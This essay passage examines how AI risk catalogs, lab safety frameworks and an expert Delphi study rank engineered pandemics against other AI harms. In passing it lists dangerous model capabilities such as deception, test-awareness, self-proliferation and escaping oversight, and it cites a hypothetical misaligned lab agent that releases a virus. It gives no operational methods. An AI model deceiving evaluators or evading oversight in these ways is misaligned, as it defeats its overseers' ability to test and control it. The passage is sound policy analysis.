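The larger change is to the framework that the profile supplements. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, lists this task alongside an instruction to build and maintain AI evaluations related to national security. In August 2026 the online copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

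The recommendation refers to the framework, not the generative AI profile, but its three subjects match three of the profile's risks fairly closely: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. If NIST applied the recommendation to the profile and dropped all three, CBRN would be first of nine risks instead of first of 12, and the two risks with the most tags in the table above would be gone. Biological weapons would then look more prominent by every count, without any new evidence about them.

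### Five other broad catalogs

Other general catalogs differ over whether to name biological weapons at all, and the difference mostly comes from the material their authors worked from.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani, Henne and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 pieces of computing research and identifies five kinds of harm. Because the research dealt largely with how automated systems treat people unequally, these include stereotyping, unfair distribution of jobs or loans, and systems that work badly for some groups. One of the five is harm to society as a whole, but it covers things like damage to democracy, culture and the environment.

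*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), usually called AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman, Zhou and colleagues, sorts what eight government policies and 16 company policies restrict or forbid into 314 categories on four levels. Companies that disagree about sexual content or political campaigning can readily agree to forbid help with biological weapons, so a catalog of prohibitions is bound to include biological weapons.

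*AILuminate* (2024), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often chatbots give harmful answers across 12 hazards, one of which is indiscriminate weapons. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, an online reference for companies that use AI, lists several dozen risks and is occasionally expanded. Its entry on "dangerous use", which covers people using AI to harm others, uses the example of a news report on whether chatbots could help plan a biological attack.

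The fifth catalog, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), comes from Marchal, Xu, Elasmar and colleagues at Google. They studied about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by tactic and by the goal of the person responsible.

| Catalog | Built from | Categories | Is biology named? | Grouped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Computing research | 5 | No | – |
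| Zeng and colleagues | Government and company policies | 4 at the top level, 314 at the lowest | Yes, at the lowest level | Other weapons, under violence and extremism |
| MLCommons | Hazards chosen for testing chatbots | 12 | Yes, within one hazard | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives |
| IBM | Risks to companies using AI | Several dozen | Only in an example | Other misuse, such as spreading disinformation |
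| Marchal and colleagues | About 200 reported cases | Two families of tactics | No | – |

The number of categories in a catalog indicates very little about its concern for biology. AIR 2024 has the most, at 314, and one covers biological weapons alone. MLCommons has 12 and includes biological weapons in a shared hazard category. These proportions don't measure severity, so the smaller total is no reason to prefer MLCommons.

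How a catalog groups biological weapons affects the kind of response they get. AIR 2024 puts them near guns and explosives, as content that a chatbot should refuse to produce. This suits a content moderator deciding whether to block an answer, but it fits less well with the robotic laboratory that worried the Johns Hopkins researchers, which might never produce any text to block.

### Why a catalog of incidents leaves biology out

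Marchal and colleagues found that the most common tactics involved imitating people, such as by faking a politician's voice or a celebrity's face. Most of the people responsible wanted to sway opinion, make money or harass someone, and few needed much technical skill. The categories don't include weapons. Other catalogs built this way will probably leave them out too, for reasons that have little to do with how bad a biological attack would be.

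Rare events tend to be absent from short records. Suppose that people attempted AI-assisted biological attacks at random times, at an average rate of r per year, and that reporters heard about every attempt. The study covered 15 months, or 1.25 years. The chance of seeing no attempts in that time is

P(none) = e^(−1.25r)

If there is an average of one attempt every ten years (r = 0.1), the chance of an empty record is 88%. At two attempts a year, it is still 8%. By the usual statistical standard, which requires a chance below 5%, 15 empty months count as evidence against a rate only if it exceeds about 2.4 attempts a year. The record can therefore show little more than that such attacks were not common.

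Reporters will not hear about every attempt at misuse. A faked video works only if people see it, so that kind of misuse is easy to notice. But a person trying to grow a pathogen has strong reasons to hide the work, and if a company or the police stop him early, they may not disclose how he went about it.

Catalogs built from incidents count events regardless of how many people die, so a single biological attack would not change the overall picture much. In a collection of 200 cases, it would make up 0.5%, the same as one advertisement with a fake celebrity in it.

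A list based on real cases is still useful to a company that runs a social network. The company will deal with impersonation every day and may never encounter a bioterrorist, and the list keeps it from spending its budget on whatever is most frightening. But it would be a mistake to treat such a list as complete, because Marchal and colleagues described only misuse that had been reported.

NIST's evidence on biological weapons consisted of experiments in which people planned attacks with and without a chatbot. These experiments allowed a catalog with a fairly high bar for evidence to include a harm that, as far as anyone knew, had never happened.

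### A profile written for severe harms

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, where Newman works, uses NIST's framework but focuses on larger harms. Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues first published it in 2023 and revised it in January 2025. They ask developers of large general-purpose models to work out whether a model could have severe or catastrophic effects. Dan Hendrycks, lead author on the overview that opens with bioterrorism, is a coauthor.

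Although the Berkeley group's guidance is concerned with catastrophe, it doesn't put biology first, because the group arranged it by the four functions in NIST's framework (govern, map, measure and manage risks). The guidance lists biological weapons, along with cyberattacks, among several examples of how people could misuse a powerful model. They have no chapter of their own, so they are less prominent in its headings than in those of NIST's profile, which has an entry for CBRN.

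The Berkeley profile gives biological misuse more weight than NIST's does through its requirements for developers. The Berkeley group wants them to set limits on unacceptable risk in advance, test for dangerous capabilities, including help with CBRN weapons, and hold back or stop a model that exceeds the limits. NIST suggests similar steps, but they are scattered among 212 actions that also cover watermarks and supplier contracts, while the Berkeley profile makes them a priority. The Berkeley profile also gives this added weight to every other harm that could be catastrophic.

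## Which catastrophe-focused documents put engineered pandemics first, and on what argument?

Hendrycks and colleagues open with bioterrorism and give the fullest argument for treating pandemics as a special danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also begin their main safety frameworks with biological and chemical weapons, or with CBRN as a whole. But other authors who cover only severe harms, including people who worked at those three companies, put weapons in the middle or near the end of their lists, so a focus on severe harms does not by itself put biology first.

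### The argument in the Center for AI Safety's overview

In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism ahead of people deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda, and the concentration of power. Biosecurity is also the first of the chapter's suggestions. In the chapter's illustrative story, a company's biological design model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus uses it to make one that kills millions.

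Their argument begins with what a pathogen can do after someone releases it. They put the deaths from the Black Death at 200 million (the high end of historians' estimates), which they equate to four billion today. An engineered disease, they argue, could be deadlier than a natural one or spread more easily. Unlike the nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, it could also pass from person to person. If cases doubled every four days, one infection would become 2²⁵ infections, or about 33 million, in 100 days. (The rate is invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home.)

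The next step concerns who could make such a thing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. The price of gene synthesis, which means making DNA to order, was halving about every 15 months, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of 256 in ten years. Benchtop machines could also let people make DNA themselves, without the screening that applies to orders from a supplier. They then claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one:

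chance per year ≈ N × p

Here N is the number of people able to cause a pandemic, and p is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Suppose p is 1 in 100 million. With 30,000 such people, the chance of a pandemic is 0.03% a year. If AI assistants raised the number to 3 million, it would be 3%. Much of the argument depends on this multiplication, since AI could raise the risk a hundredfold without inventing anything new, by teaching more people what a few already know.

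The multiplication works only if p is the same for the newcomers. It could be higher, since today's experts have careers to lose and went through years of supervised training, while a novice who asks a chatbot for a virus may already want to hurt people. It could be much lower, because a novice who knows the steps may be unable to carry them out in a laboratory. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

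Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI could help design worse pathogens than any that exist. Their main example is the drug-discovery system behind the 40,000 nerve agents, which researchers had set to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. They say similar methods could work for pathogens. This is the weakest step in the argument. A nerve agent is a single molecule, and the system only had to predict how poisonous each one would be. A pandemic virus has to enter human cells, copy itself, spread between people and get past the immune system, and a toxicity score predicts none of those things. They also mention AI's success at predicting protein shapes, which is closer to the problem, though in 2023 it was some distance from designing a whole virus.

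The last step in the argument is that defense is slower than attack. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. Lockdowns earlier in the pandemic had caused a global recession, and the disease still killed millions. Omicron is good evidence that a virus can spread faster than people can respond, but it had evolved through two years of circulation in humans. A virus from a laboratory would not have that advantage unless its makers copied one that had already spread.

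The argument mixes severity with probability. Because pathogens spread by themselves and defenses lag, there is reason to expect a very large death toll from a successful attack. The growing number of people capable of an attack is a reason to expect more attempts. Someone who doubts that chatbots can turn novices into virologists could therefore accept all of Hendrycks and colleagues' claims about the size of the harm and still think bioterrorism unlikely.

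### Do Hendrycks and colleagues call their order a ranking?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" discusses bioterrorism first, but gives no reason for this when introducing it. The paper says that some of the catastrophes it describes are "more likely than others", but not which ones. It calls the power that AI may give to malicious actors "one of the most severe threats humanity will face in the coming decades", but that covers the whole chapter, and "one of" allows for other threats as severe. It also says bioterrorism could threaten humanity's existence. That doesn't set bioterrorism apart, because the paper counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe and says that the concentration of power, the last danger in the same chapter, could possibly lead to one.

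Some of the order has an ordinary explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss concentration of power last in its chapter because it would partly be a reaction to the dangers before it. Governments frightened by bioterrorism, runaway agents and disinformation might turn to mass surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few. AI systems that escape human control fill the last of the four main chapters, and Hendrycks and colleagues say those problems are more technical than the rest. It seems natural to leave the most technical material until late in a paper for a wide audience.

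They had another reason to expect readers to take pandemics seriously. A few weeks before the overview appeared, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement signed by leading AI scientists and executives. The signatories called on the world to treat AI extinction risk as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell, 2023). They used pandemics as an example of a danger that everyone already accepts.

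So listing bioterrorism first is decent evidence that they consider it very serious, but weak evidence that they consider it worse than losing control of AI.

### The frameworks of three AI companies

A company's safety framework attaches precautions to each dangerous capability it names. Unlike with the overview, readers can therefore judge a risk's rank both by where it appears in the document and by what precautions it requires. The table compares the main frameworks of three companies.

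| Company and version | Categories, in order | Harm in scope | Where the strictest measures apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | **Known types of chemical and biological weapon**; **novel chemical and biological weapons**; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | The most severe, such as existential threats | Automated research and development |
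| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | **Biological and chemical**; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Severe harm | Depends on the level a model reaches |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | **CBRN**; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Severe harm, and smaller "significant" harm in some categories | Automated machine learning research |

#### Anthropic

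The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts chemical and biological weapons in the first two of its table's four rows. The first row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The second covers novel weapons that could cause a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars would otherwise have to recruit.

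For the top row, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls against theft. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, distinguishes these commitments, which Anthropic makes whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations to the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic will promote them but not follow them unconditionally. Under one of them, security for models in the novel-weapons row would likely have to withstand well-resourced attackers.

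But the strictest recommendations in the table are in its last row, on AI that can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic wants developers of such AI to show that not even users backed by the most powerful states could misuse the model, and that their own staff, up to the chief executive, could not get around the rules. Its reason is that automated AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more)" develop very quickly. The recommendations get stricter toward the bottom of the table, so if strictness reflects severity, the threats are listed roughly from least to most severe.

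Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times in 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, the October 2024 edition covered CBRN weapons and autonomous research. The February 2026 rewrite narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological weapons. Its row for novel weapons required potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the May revision changed this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

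Anthropic's current wording sets a lower threshold for destruction (a disaster like COVID-19 is enough) and is more specific about the expertise a model must replace. The row stayed second after these changes.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts biological and chemical capabilities first of three "Tracked Categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the current version, lists five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Engineered pandemics fit these well, since nobody can recall a virus after its release. But a severe harm would not qualify if nobody knew how to measure it, or if it came on slowly and could be undone.

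OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, according to the definitions reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

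OpenAI measures the help a model provides against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, while Anthropic, in its row on novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore count as providing more uplift under one company's definition than under another's.

OpenAI has not always put biology first. The "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed cybersecurity first, followed by CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version moved biology and chemistry above cybersecurity and dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document again lists cybersecurity first, followed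 by CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI (2026) said on the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

Most likely, nobody at OpenAI treats the order as a severity ranking. If it were one, the company would have decided that biology was worse than hacking and then decided the reverse while keeping the document that put biology first. The order also does not predict which category will cause trouble first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, which is second on the list.

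#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins its misuse section with CBRN, followed by cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and covers machine learning research and misalignment in a later section. These names are in alphabetical order. So were the four categories of the 2024 version, as summarized in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind later broadened biosecurity to CBRN and dropped autonomy as a separate heading, which was enough to move CBRN from second to first. The alphabetical order might be a coincidence, but as with NIST's list, it makes CBRN's position very weak evidence of its priority.

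The measures attached to each category are more informative, though they also need careful reading. Google DeepMind recommends security levels, based on a RAND scale, for protecting a model's weights from theft. It recommends level 2+ for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that can replace whole teams of researchers. These levels don't necessarily mean that Google DeepMind thinks CBRN attacks are less bad than fast AI progress.

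Google DeepMind says that defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so a leak of the weights "could be highly damaging", which resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about slow defenses. But it also expects the people who would gain most from CBRN help to have low or medium resources, which makes them unlikely to be able to steal a well-guarded model. Its level 2+ recommendation for CBRN therefore reflects the thief's abilities as well as the size of the harm. It recommends the same level for manipulation because that harm comes more slowly and society can adapt. When introducing the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it addressed risks "in proportion to their severity", but readers can't infer from the security levels alone which risks it considers most severe.

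Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant but not severe harm. Of the misuse categories (CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation), only CBRN has one. A model that helps people carry out smaller CBRN attacks now goes through a review of the remaining risk before release. This lower threshold is better evidence of the company's priorities than the order in which the framework lists the categories. One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

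### Authors who set a high threshold and don't begin with biology

Shevlane and colleagues wrote about how developers should test AI models for extreme risks. The 21 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They set their threshold at damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society and politics, such as a war between states. They then list nine dangerous capabilities:

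1. Cyber-offense
2. Deception
3. Persuasion and manipulation
4. Political strategy
5. **Weapons acquisition**
6. Long-horizon planning
7. AI development
8. Situational awareness (a model knowing, for example, whether someone is testing it)
9. Self-proliferation (a model copying itself and getting resources to keep running)

Shevlane and colleagues put weapons exactly in the middle of their list of dangerous capabilities. One example in that entry is a model that could assemble a biological weapon with human help or give usable instructions for one. They call the list non-exhaustive and say that further research should work out which combinations of capabilities are most dangerous. That matters for biology because a real attack would need more than one capability. For example, an AI system that helped a terrorist through months of laboratory work would need long-horizon planning, and perhaps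 deception to get materials past a supplier.

The list seems to go from capabilities useful for attacking or influencing people to those that would help an AI system escape oversight. That order makes sense for a testing program, but it is unrelated to how many people each capability could kill.

Critch and Russell place terrorism fifth of six. They wanted categories that together cover every way AI could harm a whole society, so they used a decision tree, adapted from the fault trees that safety engineers draw. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the creators of an AI system:

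- Is there a unified group accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
- Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
- Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
- Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
- Were they acting for a state? If not, it is **Type 5, criminal weaponization**, which includes terrorism. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

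Critch and Russell place deliberate attacks late because their question about intention comes late. They ask about accountability first because the other questions assume that someone is accountable, and Type 1 covers the cases those questions would miss. They do not order the types by severity. In one Type 1 story, automated companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen to the point that humanity may die out, without any deliberate attack. In a less drastic one, software that predicts crime makes it harder for innocent people to find work.

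Biological misuse doesn't have one place in this scheme either. A government's biological weapons program would be Type 6. A lone terrorist using a commercial chatbot is harder to classify, because the questions are about the AI's makers, who didn't intend the attack. Taken literally, the tree would put the case in Type 3 if the company hadn't expected a substantial risk, and in Type 4 if it had and went ahead anyway. Critch and Russell note that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, as one based on whether the date is a prime number would be. They chose to sort by accountability because it helps show which policies might work.

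The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), which also covers labor markets, puts biological and chemical risks last under malicious use, after criminal activity, influence and manipulation, and cyberattacks. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists malicious use as the first of the report's three categories, before malfunctions and systemic risks. The biological part starts on page 64 of more than 200, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia post.

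The order may reflect the strength of the evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues find that AI can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk. This explanation doesn't quite fit the rest of the list, which puts manipulation before hacking, even though they describe criminals as actively using AI for hacking and the use of AI for manipulation as not yet widespread. The list could equally run from least to most severe, starting with scams and ending with pandemics.

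The press release for the same report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists biological misuse before cyberattacks. This order differs from the report's, so it probably isn't a ranking by severity.

### What the scope threshold does and what authors choose

Restricting a list to catastrophic harms raises biology's position even if no one has compared biology with the other harms. In the MIT repository, the subdomain that contains weapons is ninth of 24, after unfair discrimination, toxic content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, security holes in AI systems, false information, a polluted information ecosystem, and disinformation and surveillance. Suppose an author copies the list and deletes whatever could not plausibly kill tens of thousands of people. If this removes only the first seven, weapons move to second.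 If it also removes disinformation and surveillance, weapons move to first. In both cases, the author has judged that weapons meet the threshold but has not ranked them against the other harms that remain.

After such a cut, an entry's position is one more than the number of remaining entries above it. If the list had been ordered from most to least severe, the cut could not have changed any remaining entry's position, because every entry above it would also have remained. Weapons move up in the example only because the MIT list is not ordered by severity.

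A shorter list also makes it easier for biology to come first by chance. In random order, biology would come first in one out of 24 lists of 24 categories, but in one out of three lists of three. If Anthropic's two rows on weapons are treated as one subject, Anthropic and OpenAI each have three categories and Google DeepMind has four. The chance of biology coming first in all three frameworks at random would then be 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 3%. This is weaker evidence of a shared judgment than it seems, because the companies don't write in isolation. Google DeepMind links to the other two companies' frameworks among those it says informed its own. And if Google DeepMind's order is simply alphabetical, the calculation should include only the other two frameworks, which raises the chance to one in nine.

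Shevlane and colleagues wrote in the same year as Hendrycks and colleagues, about harms on a similarly large scale, and were as free to choose what came first. They listed hacking first and weapons fifth. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore chose to put bioterrorism first, since their threshold for severity did not require that order.

How a document words its threshold can also favor pandemics over slower harms. Suppose an AI system used in hospitals makes mistakes that kill 100 people a day worldwide, or 36,500 in a year. That total is in the tens of thousands, but whether it counts as an extreme harm depends on whether the threshold applies to total deaths or to a single event. Critch and Russell would include it, since they count harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude it, because the harm is gradual and the hospitals could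 switch the system off, although the deaths are irreversible. Shevlane and colleagues leave out models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing accuracy tests already deal with such failures. They also leave out structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals less about them. They say that both kinds of risk are important.

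An engineered pandemic that killed millions would pass all of these tests.

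## What happened when experts rated the severity of the catalog's own categories?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains was likely to be by 2030. The repository itself has no severity ratings, though Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson worked on both projects. Subdomain 4.2, which contains biological weapons, came first or close to first on every measure. But it also contains hacking, and most of the published expert comments on it are about hacking.

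### How the panel rated the risks

The team ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In September 2025 the panelists gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, the other panelists' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 panelists, 214 completed all three rounds.

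Panelists rated only the subdomains in which they claimed expertise, about eight each on average. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective ones. The team deliberately kept the second description short because a specific budget might have anchored people on a number that even experts would struggle to interpret. Different experts may therefore have imagined very different policies.

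The five levels cover ten kinds of harm. These are three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
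| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

An outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the bottom row in any column, so the scale implies a dollar value per death, which changes from row to row. The severe level starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the columns may not match in severity. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths, and say that only a separate Delphi study on the scale itself could settle such questions.

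### Three measures, three rankings

These are the five subdomains with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Subdomain | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
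| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less |

Mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points the experts gave:

mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here p₁ is the share of points on negligible harm and p₅ the share on catastrophic harm. By this measure, the five categories score almost the same. Weapons and cyberattacks tie with dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, and all three score 0.05 higher than false information on a scale that spans four points. From this column alone, a reader could fairly conclude that the experts consider AI-assisted weapons about as bad as chatbots that get facts wrong.

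The chance of catastrophe separates them much more. It is 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 1.6 times the figure for false information.

Both columns can be right, because the average treats the five levels as evenly spaced. Suppose experts give risk A a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 25% of severe, 40% of substantial and 15% of minor. For risk B they give 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Both risks have a mean severity of 3.5. If harm is measured in deaths and each level counts as its minimum, the expected toll is about 200,000 for A and 100,000 for B. Almost all of those deaths come from the catastrophic level, which scores only one point higher than severe.

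The published figures also show where false information made up the ground. Take out the points for catastrophe, and the average level of the rest is

weapons and cyberattacks: (3.49 − 5 × 0.210) ÷ 0.790 ≈ 3.09

false information: (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) ÷ 0.872 ≈ 3.21

The experts expected somewhat more harm from false information than from weapons and hacking if nothing catastrophic happens. That seems reasonable, given how many people chatbots already misinform. But the chance of catastrophe is the better guide to a danger like a pandemic, which matters mainly because of its worst outcomes.

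The gap between 21.0% and 12.8% is probably real, though it could be tiny. The two intervals overlap, from 15.1% to 18.1%, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. A rough calculation that treats the two groups of raters as independent puts the 8.2-point gap between 0.5 and 16 points. The half-point lead of dangerous capabilities over weapons and cyberattacks is too small to be meaningful.

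The third measure came from a separate question, which showed the whole panel all 24 subdomains and let each panelist pick up to three that they were most concerned about causing harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the panel, ahead of power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Its share was about twice the 12.5% that each subdomain would have got if everyone had picked three at random. Still, nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick it, and its lead over power centralization amounts to fewer than ten people.

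Experts' concern about a risk can differ a good deal from how severe they rate it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may catch their attention for reasons other than severity, or that experts care about things the scale doesn't capture. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, so their high severity rating probably isn't just specialists exaggerating the importance of their own subject.

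Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every subdomain by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes engineered pandemics, fell from 21% to 12%. In this scenario that was the same as the chance for environmental harm, which covers things like the electricity use and carbon footprint of data centers. The experts may have thought that countermeasures work well against weapons and hacking, or that some were already under way. The number may also have fallen further simply because it started higher. The study's design can't distinguish these explanations.

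### How much of the rating concerns biology?

The experts gave one set of points to the whole of subdomain 4.2, so nobody can work back from 21% to a figure for biological weapons. Suppose b is the chance of a biological catastrophe and c the chance of one from everything else in the subdomain, and that the two are independent. Then

1 − (1 − b) × (1 − c) = 0.21

If b is 1%, c has to be about 20%, and if b is 15%, c has to be about 7%. So someone could have arrived at the panel's number whether they thought biological weapons were a minor part of the problem or most of it.

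The financial column makes the first reading more plausible. A cyberattack, or many of them together, can count as catastrophic without killing anybody if the losses reach $100 billion. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot with six experts, because estimates already put the current damage from some risks above $10 billion a year. One panelist still objected that cyberattacks "already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating", and put that rating at $20 billion a year. The panelist may have divided $100 billion over five years. The written scale doesn't specify whether to count one event or add up five years of losses.

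A few people who read the scale this way could raise the average substantially. If ten of the subdomain's 84 raters considered the threshold already passed and put all 100 points on catastrophe, they would account for about 12 of the average's 21 percentage points, and the other 74 would need to average only about 10%. This example is hypothetical, but Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could check how many raters answered like this.

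Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion falls between severe and catastrophic. One panelist, rating job losses, asked which level to choose in that range. Hacking could easily cause losses of that size. The team decided against a sixth level because it judged that the extra precision wasn't worth the added effort for the experts.

#### What the experts wrote

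The study's supplement quotes three to five comments on each subdomain. The team chose them partly because they reflected views that several experts shared, so they are a fair guide to the panel's thinking, but they don't show how many experts held each view.

None of the five comments on subdomain 4.2 describes a biological attack. Four are only about hacking. They discuss criminals buying AI tools as a service, the theft of AI models, and a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The fifth, on who should be responsible, mentions "bio and chem tooling" in a list that also includes robotics and cyber operations.

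The experts' remarks on biology are mostly under subdomain 7.2, dangerous capabilities. One expert argued that specialized biology models pose "massive CBRN risks if they advance" and held their developers primarily responsible. Another chose dangerous capabilities as a top concern partly because of bioengineering risks, which they called improbable but very damaging, and thought containment would be impossible once the capabilities spread. A comment under subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, describes a scenario in which an AI system running laboratory experiments creates a virus while trying to solve a human problem. The virus leaks and kills everyone, but this isn't biological misuse because no person intended the harm.

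One panelist's three top concerns were AI-enabled cyberweapons, AI misuse for chemical and biological threats, and the neglect of AI welfare. The supplement quotes this comment under both dangerous capabilities and AI welfare. The panelist had to pick three different subdomains, and probably chose 4.2 for cyberweapons and 7.2 for biological weapons. If so, at least one vote prompted by biological weapons counted toward dangerous capabilities (7.2) and not toward 4.2, the category whose name includes weapons.

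The team recognized that subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 overlap, and gave the example of an AI that helps make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two percentages would therefore count some pandemics twice, and would also include deception, persuasion and much else.

Slattery's explanation of the results agrees with the comments. In an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, he attributed the high rank of weapons and cyberattacks to AI's skill at coding and to how much modern infrastructure depends on software. He mentioned chemical and biological weapons when he moved on to dangerous capabilities. This is one coauthor's interpretation, and the ratings can't confirm it. The team's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could easily give readers a different impression, because a headline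 there lists the most severe risks as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and "weaponization" and doesn't mention hacking.

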